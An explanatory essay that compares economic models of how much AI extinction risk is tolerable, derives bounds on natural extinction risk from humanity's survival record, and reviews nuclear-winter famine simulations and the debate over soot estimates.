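In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare average welfare over time with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, they assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year and that the extinction risk is zero. They concede that growth could be slower, since populations are ageing and research is yielding less for the same effort. Slower growth would make AI more attractive. For the scenarios with AI, they try growth rates from 5% to 40% and several kinds of extinction risk.

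With the 3% discount rate, 30% growth and θ = 1.5 that gave the 0.28% threshold, the planner would also accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years later. The two results are nearly equivalent, because at a 3% discount rate everything after the first 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future.

In another version, AI creates a permanent extinction risk that rises with consumption towards a maximum. The planner rejects AI if that maximum exceeds about one in 11,400 a year. Stern's rate for a world without AI is about eleven times that threshold, but Growiec and Prettner's planner compares AI with a world that has no extinction risk.

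They argue in a section on extensions that this omission is harmless, because a constant hazard m that AI does not affect only adds m to the discount rate. They report results for discount rates from 0.2% to 5%, so a reader can look up the result for a higher rate. Adding Ord's estimate of 0.07% a year for other causes hardly changes a 3% discount rate, but it raises a 0.2% rate by about a third.

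A higher discount rate can either lower or raise the tolerable AI risk. With 30% growth and logarithmic utility, the tolerable risk falls from 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% to 45% at 3%. With θ = 1.5, it rises from 0.08% to 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner describe only the first pattern, in which patient people accept more risk. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the benefits of fast growth keep accumulating, and a patient planner values them more. When θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling, and AI mainly brings forward prosperity that ordinary growth would deliver eventually, so a patient planner has less reason to accept the risk.

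Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might also change the risk of extinction from other causes. It could design vaccines or help humanity settle other planets, but it could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely. They do not model these effects because they consider the danger from AI several orders of magnitude greater than any hazard it could remove. They estimate that natural causes alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that AI without any guarantee of safety would shorten it to decades.

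If AI is that dangerous, the planner should reject it whatever the background hazard is. But the hazard could still affect how much risk is tolerable. The threshold is only 0.28%, and a background hazard of 0.07% a year adds up to that in four years. A planner who expected AI to remove such a hazard could reasonably accept a risk above 0.28%, even if the actual risk from AI were far higher than that.

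The way Growiec and Prettner value life does more to explain their low thresholds. They measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, and their results imply a starting level of about 47,000. This looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, that starting level makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. At θ = 2, they find a tolerable risk of about 0.001%, while Jones finds 4.9%. The gap between the two papers therefore comes largely from how they value life, and knowing the true background hazard would not close it.

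### Bostrom's patients

Bostrom measures success by how long existing people live. His go/no-go rule, which produced the 97% threshold from life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, also allows for changes in the quality of life:

tolerable AI risk = 1 − (years without AI × quality without AI) / (years with AI × quality with AI)

If AI extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the tolerable risk would be 33%. If AI also made life twice as good, the tolerable risk would be 67%. The tolerable risk can therefore be high even if AI does not cure ageing.

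Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts war and new weapons among the dangers to the patient, but they appear in his formulas only through the average person's death rate. He takes the 1,400 years from the mortality of healthy people in their early twenties, and the 40 years from life expectancy and the median age of the world's population. These statistics come from a world that has not gone extinct, so neither figure includes an allowance for extinction. His baseline risk of extinction is therefore in effect zero, despite his warnings about it.

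He comes closer to including a background hazard when he considers how long to wait before launching superintelligence. He doubles the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 5% to represent the danger that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread bioweapons or provoke a major war, and the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. The extra 2.5 percentage points are about fourteen times the yearly rate implied by a one-in-six risk per century, so a plausible background hazard would barely affect his timing.

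Extinction risk from other causes matters much more to a planner who cares about humanity's survival rather than how long each individual lives. If the AI risk is now 10%, then under Bostrom's formula, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points, because people die while they wait. Replacing the individual death rate with a background extinction risk of 0.18% a year, and assuming that successful AI would remove it, lowers that threshold to about 0.16 points. Damon Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk* uses this second kind of comparison.

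Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate also overstates how much a short delay would harm existing people. He reports that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, which is less than a third of the rate in his model. A constant death rate gives the right average lifespan but predicts too many deaths in the early years, so it counts people as dying during a brief pause when most of them would survive it.

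### The assumptions compared

Few models assign a separate number to the background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, starting from Stern's 0.1% a year, but they study technology in general rather than one particular decision about AI.

| Model | What the planner maximises | The world without advanced AI | Extinction rate from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review (climate change) | Welfare of all generations | Not applicable | 0.1% a year, used as time preference |
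| Jones, 2023, first model | Welfare of a constant population | Consumption stays constant | None; a constant rate would cancel out |
| Jones, 2023, second model | Total welfare of a population with births and deaths | 2% growth; 1% of people die each year | None; the individual death rate has the same effect |
| Houlden, extensions | Discounted welfare of a constant population | 2% growth while AI is off | None stated; the discount rate can include it |
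| Jones, 2025 | One person's lifetime welfare in the baseline | Not considered; AI arrives regardless | None; could enter the discount factor |
| Growiec and Prettner | Average welfare over time | 1.75% growth | None in the main results; a constant rate would add to the discount rate |
| Bostrom | Quality-adjusted life-years of existing people | 40 more years of life on average | None separately; wider dangers can raise the death rate |

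## How long humans have survived, and what that says about natural extinction

Humans have faced asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for at least 200,000 years without dying out, which limits how dangerous those hazards can be. This survival record covers unknown hazards as well as known ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected the method of listing every natural hazard and adding up the estimated chances that each kills everyone, because the list might miss a hazard that nobody has discovered yet.

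### From a survival record to an upper bound

Suppose natural causes carry a one in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, or more precisely 0.0069%. Over 200,000 years, the survival formula e^(−mt) gives:

mt = 0.000069 × 200,000 = 13.8

chance of survival = e^(−13.8) ≈ one in a million

Humans would have needed extraordinary luck to last this long at that rate. At one in 87,000 a year, mt is 2.3 and the chance of survival is 10%, so surviving would be lucky but not remarkable. At one in 100 million a year, the baseline that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for comparison, the chance of survival is 99.8%.

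The upper bound comes from running the calculation backwards. Choose the smallest survival probability, L, that seems believable, and solve for the hazard:

m = −ln(L) / t

An L of 10% gives the likely ceiling, and an L of one in a million gives the near-certain one. Doubling the length of the record halves both ceilings, so they depend on the date chosen for its start.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Likely ceiling, per year | Near-certain ceiling, per year |
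|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The Moroccan fossils may have more primitive skulls, so not everyone would start the count there. The two-million-year record covers the whole genus *Homo*, which survived the loss of several species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. *Homo sapiens* is now the only species left, so the genus could not survive losing it. The ceiling of one in 870,000 from the genus's record is therefore less secure than the ceiling of one in 87,000 from our own species' record.

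Neither ceiling is an estimate of the hazard. If humans had a 10% chance of surviving this long at some rate, the probability that the true rate is at least that high need not be 10%, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began by considering every rate equally plausible, and then learned that humans had survived 200,000 years, would give a 10% probability to an annual hazard above one in 87,000 and expect a hazard of about one in 200,000. Someone who began by giving equal weight to each tenfold range between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 would give about a 0.6% probability to a hazard above one in 87,000 and expect a hazard of about one in 1.1 million. The second person's mean horizon would be roughly 17 million years, but about nine-tenths of it would come from rates below one in ten million, which are too low for 200,000 years of survival to test.

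Humanity's long survival is much stronger evidence against high rates of natural extinction than against low ones. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, humans would have had about a one in 10^87 chance of lasting 200,000 years. If the background hazard is that high today, almost all of it must come from dangers that earlier humans did not face.

### Other species and mass extinctions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their result against the fossil record of other animals. Their highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, meaning that a typical species has a one in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Their lowest is about one in 43 million, from a method based on genetic family trees that some researchers have criticized. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate for vertebrates of two extinctions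 per 10,000 species per century, or one in 500,000 a year. That may be too high, because De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, found evidence that the normal rate is well below one extinction per million species-years.

All these rates are below one in 87,000, but the higher ones exceed the ceiling of one in 870,000 derived from the genus *Homo*. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in 560,000 would have a 2.7% chance of lasting two million years. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere, are very numerous and eat almost anything, although their large bodies and long generations tend to raise their risk.

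Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) are a closer comparison. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction risk was constant over time, those medians imply a risk of about one in 890,000 or one in 1.4 million per year, respectively. Our ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, a danger that *Homo sapiens* no longer faces.

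Mass extinctions are rarer still. Five major and 13 lesser ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, an average of about one every 30 million years. Even if each were certain to kill all humans, they would add only about one in 30 million to the yearly risk of extinction.

### Asteroids and super-eruptions

Asteroids about a kilometre across hit the Earth often enough to matter over the lifetime of a species. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids, estimates that there are about 830 of this size and that one hits the Earth about every 640,000 years on average. Such an impact might do damage worldwide, but some researchers doubt that it would cause a global catastrophe, let alone extinction.

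The danger of extinction comes from much larger objects, which could throw up enough dust and sulphur to disrupt photosynthesis. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, estimated that an asteroid more than 5 km across hits the Earth every 30 to 60 million years, and *NEOMOD 3* puts the interval near the short end of that range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a 1994 estimate of 6 million years, so by the newer estimates these impacts are five to ten times rarer than they assumed. The *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) puts the threshold for the extinction of species at about 10 km, and an object of that size hits once every few hundred million years.

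Super-eruptions are far more frequent. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018), the statistician Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated that a volcano ejects at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material about once every 17,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. An earlier estimate was 1.1 million years. If every such eruption killed everyone, the hazard would be well above the likely ceiling of one in 87,000. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the rate exceeds their near-certain ceiling too, but one in 17,000 is slightly below one in 14,000.)

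*Homo sapiens* must have lived through about twelve super-eruptions, so most of them evidently do not kill everyone. The ceilings on natural extinction risk roughly limit how deadly they could be. With one eruption every 17,000 years, the risk from super-eruptions alone would exceed the ceiling of one in 87,000 a year if each had more than a 20% chance of causing extinction. The longer record of the genus lowers the limit on that chance to 2%.

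The best-studied case is Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted about 74,000 years ago. Sparks (2022), in *Supervolcanic eruption*, reports expert estimates that it cooled the planet by 3 to 5°C for several years. Sparks also reports that some researchers believe the eruption nearly wiped out our species, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt. They point out that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, that sediments in East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, and that the populations of most great ape species did not collapse at the time. But they accept that the evidence cannot rule out a brief disaster followed by a quick recovery.

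Recent work has made it more plausible that the effects of super-eruptions are relatively mild. Sulphur from these eruptions forms tiny particles that cool the climate by blocking sunlight, and how much they cool it depends on their size. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Volcanic Eruptions May Not Cause Catastrophic Cooling*, argue that simulations of these eruptions are unreliable because too little information about the particles survives. According to State of the Planet (2024), a Columbia University news site, the team found that the cooling would probably not exceed 1.5°C, whereas earlier studies had suggested 2 to 8°C. McGraw and Polvani (2025) also expect only modest changes in rainfall almost everywhere.

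Ice cores provide more direct evidence about how long the cooling lasted. *Ice core evidence for the Los Chocoyos supereruption disputes millennial-scale climate impact* (Innes, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) identifies ash from a Guatemalan super-eruption in ice from both Greenland and Antarctica and dates it to about 79,500 years ago. The eruption put roughly eight times as much sulphur into the stratosphere as Tambora did in 1815, yet the climate recovered within decades. This is evidence against a long volcanic winter, but a short, severe one remains possible. The temperature records have a resolution of only 10 to 20 years, so they could barely show a few years of cold that ruined harvests and killed a great many people.

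The table below compares these hazards with rarer ones, whose intervals come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

| Event | Average interval | How close it comes to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | Our species has survived about twelve |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 640,000 years | Worldwide damage at most |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 30–60 million years | Could disrupt photosynthesis |
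| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 20–30 million years | Some coincided with mass extinctions |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | Possible cause of mass extinction |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | Possible cause of mass extinction |
| Vacuum collapse (a change in the state of empty space) | Over 1 billion years | Would destroy the Earth |

If every event in the last five rows killed everyone, and each occurred at the shortest interval in its row, the combined hazard would be about one in 10 million a year. That is more than a hundred times below the likely ceiling for our species. Ord's figure for all natural risks is one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year, which is about ten times this total. The difference allows for super-eruptions, disease and hazards nobody has identified.

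### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived can study its own record of survival. If a species takes a very long time to produce scientists, those scientists will find a long history behind them, even if the species was in great danger throughout and survived by luck.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records understate the risk of the deadliest catastrophes, because only survivors can examine them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a super-eruption in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Half of all histories then contain no eruption, and another 5% contain an eruption with survivors. Of the 55% of histories in which humans survive, only about 9% contain an eruption, so taking that frequency at face value would understate the 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of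 the event. They concluded that the historical record cannot be used to reliably estimate the chance of an event that nobody could survive.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far such a bias could shift their bounds. They assumed that humans could study their own past only after reaching some further stage, such as developing language or science, and recalculated the bounds given that humans reached this stage before going extinct. In their simplest model, humans have the same chance of reaching it every year. However small that chance is, the likely ceiling rises only from one in 87,000 to roughly one in 50,000, and the near-certain ceiling from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000.

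The effect is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for science to develop. At a rate of 0.1% a year, almost every species dies out within a few thousand years, so the few that produce scientists must do so unusually early. Those scientists would find that their species had survived for about 1,000 years, far less than the 200,000 years humans have survived.

The bound fails only if it was almost impossible for science to develop earlier than it did. If humans always needed exactly 195,000 years to become capable of studying their past, only the remaining 5,000 years would count as evidence, and the likely ceiling would rise to about one in 2,200 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, humans would have had about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives one in 200 million).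 Anyone who accepts that humans could have been that lucky should also accept that science might have developed early by chance.

A less rigid version of the model needs about 16 unlikely steps to make a 200,000-year record unsurprising at a hazard of one in 14,000 per year. With that many steps, the chance of completing them all within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Archaeology suggests that the timing varied more than this, since some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

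In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further and argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that survivors see unusually few catastrophes, but points out that survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. He argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlook this second effect, and that the two cancel out.

Suppose that a species has survived for eleven million years and finds evidence of one super-eruption, that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing it, and that the chance of an eruption per million years is either 50% or one in eleven. The species would have had a 0.14% chance of surviving at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower one, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the bias that Ćirković and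 colleagues identified. Combining the two favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1, the same ratio the species would get from the eruption count if eruptions were harmless.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the 2019 models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat humanity's survival up to the scientific stage as background knowledge, so they don't use it as evidence about the hazard rate. If that evidence is included, the likelihood of a hazard rate m is e^(−mt) times a constant, and the original bounds still hold, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. A Martian watching the Earth would draw the same conclusion from humanity's history, and Thomas sees no reason for humans with the same facts to draw a different one.

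Thomas holds that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. He acknowledges that this step in his argument is open to dispute, and some theories of how to reason about one's own existence reject it. The dispute has little practical effect here, because his view would leave the likely ceiling at one in 87,000, and the simplest version of the correction raises it by less than a factor of two.

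Some of the other evidence also avoids the problem. *NEOMOD 3* starts from asteroids now in orbit, whose number does not depend on whether anyone survived past impacts. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded with 99.9% confidence that events that would destroy the whole planet occur less than once in a billion years. They based this on the Earth's relatively late formation, because if such events were common, observers would more likely find themselves on a planet that formed earlier.

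### New hazards and new vulnerabilities

The 200,000-year record applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and the same formula with 81 years of survival gives a likely ceiling of about one in 35 a year, which is far too high to be useful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are larger than natural ones, but they admit this is much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, a figure they use only as an illustration, the hazard that year would have been more than four times their near-certain ceiling for natural extinction.

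Modern conditions can also make natural hazards more dangerous. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local. The survival record is still evidence about these mixed risks. For a natural disease to have more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern life would need to have raised the risk at least 14-fold under the most cautious bound, or 870-fold under the strictest.

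Other changes since prehistory have made extinction less likely. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Early humans were few, lived in a much smaller area, and could not store food for years or track asteroids. But most people today depend on trade and industry for food, and few would know how to live without them.

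Nobody has measured the net effect of these changes, but it would have to be very large to produce the highest background hazards in the literature. If modern dependence on technology had made natural hazards ten times as dangerous, a starting risk of one in 87,000 a year would become one in 8,700 a year, or about 1.1% per century. That is still only about one-sixteenth of the yearly rate implied by a one in six chance per century.

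## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone: climate and famine simulations

Humanity's 200,000-year survival record does not cover nuclear weapons. A modeller can instead estimate their share of the background hazard as the product of two factors:

hazard from nuclear war = yearly chance of a large nuclear war × chance that such a war kills everyone

Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war is 1% a year, or 63% over a century. The extinction risk then depends only on how likely such a war is to kill everyone.

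| Chance that a large war kills everyone | Hazard per year | Chance of extinction per century | Expected horizon with no other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 10 million years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 years |

In the top row, nuclear war is about as dangerous as large asteroids, flood basalts and exploding stars combined, so a modeller could ignore it. In the bottom row, it alone accounts for the Stern Review's 0.1% a year. The multiplication treats every war alike, although a world that had just survived one would have fewer people and perhaps fewer weapons. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the evidence about the second factor comes mostly from computer simulations.

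### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the largest nuclear war discussed below, the explosions kill 360 million people, about 5% of the simulated population. Radioactive contamination of soil and water would be worst near the targets. Extinction would require something that reaches people on every continent, and the main candidate is soot.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, to review the evidence on how soot from a nuclear war might lead to famine. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), leaves out radioactive fallout. A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries smoke very high. With less fuel, the wind may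 instead spread the fire as a moving front.

How much harm the soot does depends largely on how high it rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the weather. Sunlight also warms the black particles and the air around them, so the soot rises further.

Satellites have observed this lofting after large forest fires. The fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 put smoke into the stratosphere, where it rose, spread around the world and lasted for months. But they produced only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the simulations below produces at least 250 times as much. The fires are good evidence of how soot behaves in the stratosphere, but not of how much soot a burning city would send there.

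Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly. The oceans cool more slowly but can stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. Rainfall patterns begin to change within two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also damage the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light. Crops have less light and warmth and a shorter growing season, and some never ripen.

### How many people would still have food

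In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated the resulting famine for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. For each amount, they used a climate model to calculate temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They then used a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a separate model for fish catches.

The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. In the version shown below, people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The last column shows the 6.7 billion people in the simulation minus those without food. It does not subtract people killed directly by the attack, because the modellers did not remove them from the population.

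| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Still fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion (96%) |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion (86%) |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion (79%) |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion (69%) |
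| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion (63%) |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion (20%) |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan. The last row represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which warheads also hit China. This war cools the world's cropland by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. The world's harvests provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war, so the people still fed after two years have not yet faced the worst harvests.

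In the largest simulated war, the food available in the United States, Russia and China falls by about 99% in the second year. India loses less, 65%, partly because it lies closer to the equator. Australia is an exception. Wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and its wheat harvest either grows or shrinks only slightly, because cooler weather suits the crop there. New Zealand also does better than most countries. The modellers expect both countries to receive many refugees.

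If the food left after the largest war were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about 650 calories a day, too little to live on. People survive in the simulation because the food is unevenly distributed. In the five smaller wars, equal sharing could save everyone if people also ate all the grain now fed to livestock and wasted no food at home.

These figures could be too high or too low. The modellers left out the switch to hardier crops, the use of greenhouses and the expansion of farming into more favourable regions, all of which would reduce the famine. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, the loss of pollinators and killing frosts, which would make it worse. They ran each of the five larger scenarios only once, in a single climate model. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*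 (2019), which Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes as a replay of the original 1980s study, used two climate models. This reduces the concern about errors peculiar to one model, but both models depend on an assumed initial amount of soot.

### The dispute over soot

Two main groups of scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and others at universities and civilian agencies expect a large nuclear war to cause severe cooling. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects on the climate.

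Carl Sagan and others proposed in the early 1980s that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), the physicist Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory did not directly deny that the Earth would cool, but argued that it was too uncertain by how much. Later studies predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme forecasts had, but still found that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic.

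Ross points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from policies that nuclear winter would call into question. Striking first makes little sense as a strategy if even a successful strike would starve the country that launched it. He also criticises the laboratories for not working with the university scientists. The laboratories' interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their work, but it is not evidence about how cities burn. Ross acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral and that the scientific uncertainties are real.

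Most studies find that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet substantially. The dispute is about how much soot would get there, and the National Academies found large gaps in the evidence on every step that determines this. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in past urban fires, and nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The proportion of black soot in the smoke is also highly uncertain, and it affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises. Rain might wash out much of the soot as it rises.

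The National Academies committee did not say which group was right and ran no simulations of its own. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. It concluded that these gaps prevent precise predictions for any particular war, and it called for projects in which several teams run the same scenarios and compare results.

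It also proposed that future studies simulate smaller wars, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, assuming that countries use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. If each of the 2,000 warheads produced as much soot as each warhead in the 4,400-warhead simulation, the total would be about 70 million tonnes instead of 150 million, and less if many of the warheads fell outside cities.

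The world has enough weapons for the larger war, which would use 4,400 warheads. Dnews' *«Καμπανάκι» για την αύξηση του αριθμού των πυρηνικών όπλων* (2026), a Greek news report on the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, puts the total at 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, of which 9,745 were available for use. But only 4,012 were already on missiles or submarines or at bomber bases, so a war of that size would need more than all the deployed warheads in the world, including those of countries that might not take part.

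At the launch of the report, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible advice for governments preparing for the likely effects of a war, but it is less helpful for estimating extinction risk, because almost all of that risk comes from the extreme cases.

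The soot dispute affects the expected number of deaths far more than the chance of extinction. If Reisner and colleagues are right, the famine would be much smaller and extinction through cooling very unlikely. More than five billion people could die if Robock, Toon and colleagues are right, but over a billion would still have food.

### New assessments

The United Nations last carried out a broad study of the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In December 2024, the General Assembly set up a new scientific panel on the subject. According to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the UN's work, 144 countries voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel's 21 experts will study topics ranging from radiation to agriculture and report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

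Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes how the panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026. The panel also had a session scheduled in Geneva that September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash, still listed the panel among current efforts to update the science.

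Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor and atomic bomb survivor who is one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters he hopes it will show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The 2022 famine simulation does not support this, and the panel has not yet published its findings.

A commission of health experts convened by *The Lancet* reached a more cautious conclusion in October 2026. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission examined 17 threats and found that two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, had "extinction potential" this century. An accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low. The commission warned that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region of the world, but such a famine could still leave many survivors.

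### Who might survive the worst case

Even a famine that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people alive. For nuclear war to cause extinction, every group of survivors would have to die out, including those in the places where food was easiest to find.

Australia and New Zealand are the obvious candidates for survival. All the wars that the Academies proposed for study take place in the northern hemisphere, so both countries might escape direct attack. Soot would still reach them, since the simulated smoke is only slightly thinner in the southern hemisphere, but the cooling does less damage to their farming.

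The sea would also provide some food. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories, but that is enough to feed about 50 million people at 1,911 calories a day. If the catch fell by half, it could still feed 25 million people if they had boats and fuel. Fish would do little to prevent a global famine but could keep many small coastal and island communities alive.

Some foods need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms can grow in the dark, factories can make sugar from wood, and some bacteria produce protein while feeding on methane or hydrogen. The 2022 modellers left these foods out, partly because they would be hard to produce on a large scale by the second year. A small, well-organised population would need far less of them than the whole world would. As people died, there would also be more of the remaining food for each survivor, which the simulation doesn't account for.

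These refuges might fail for several reasons. Australia's good result depends on a model of one crop, spring wheat, that leaves out killing frosts and damage from ultraviolet light. Australian farms would also have to manage without imported fuel and fertiliser. The National Academies raise the possibility that spreading snow and ice would reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cold, perhaps bringing on ice-age conditions. The famine could then last much longer than the ten years people might have planned for.

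A future war could also be larger. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s, nearly six times as many as now, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Cooling might not increase in proportion to the number of warheads, because adding more smoke makes less difference once the smoke is thick enough. But people in the worst-affected places would have even less chance of surviving.

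The greatest doubt concerns disasters that strike every refuge at once. Suppose survivors live in ten isolated regions, each with a 50% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out is about 0.1%. A 1% chance of some further disaster that kills everyone in all ten, such as an engineered disease released during the war, raises the chance of extinction to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the shared disaster. Having many refuges therefore gives little reassurance unless they are also protected against the same threats.

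None of this gives a precise figure for the second factor. The simulations suggest that it is small for famine alone, but they were not designed to estimate the chance that nobody survives. Whether someone puts it at one in 1,000 or one in 100 would depend mainly on how much weight they give to model errors and combined disasters. Survivors might also fail to rebuild, which could make the war an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct.

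### How likely a nuclear war is

One way to estimate the first factor is to count the years without a nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and those 81 years imply that the chance of a nuclear war is probably at most one in 35 a year, the same limit as for extinction.

To get an estimate instead of a ceiling, a statistician can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a war and one without:

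(0 + 1) / (81 + 2) = 1.2% a year

Adding half a year of each instead gives 0.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The record is also too short to distinguish between quite different rates. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years would be 44% at a rate of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%, so the lower rate fits the evidence only about twice as well.

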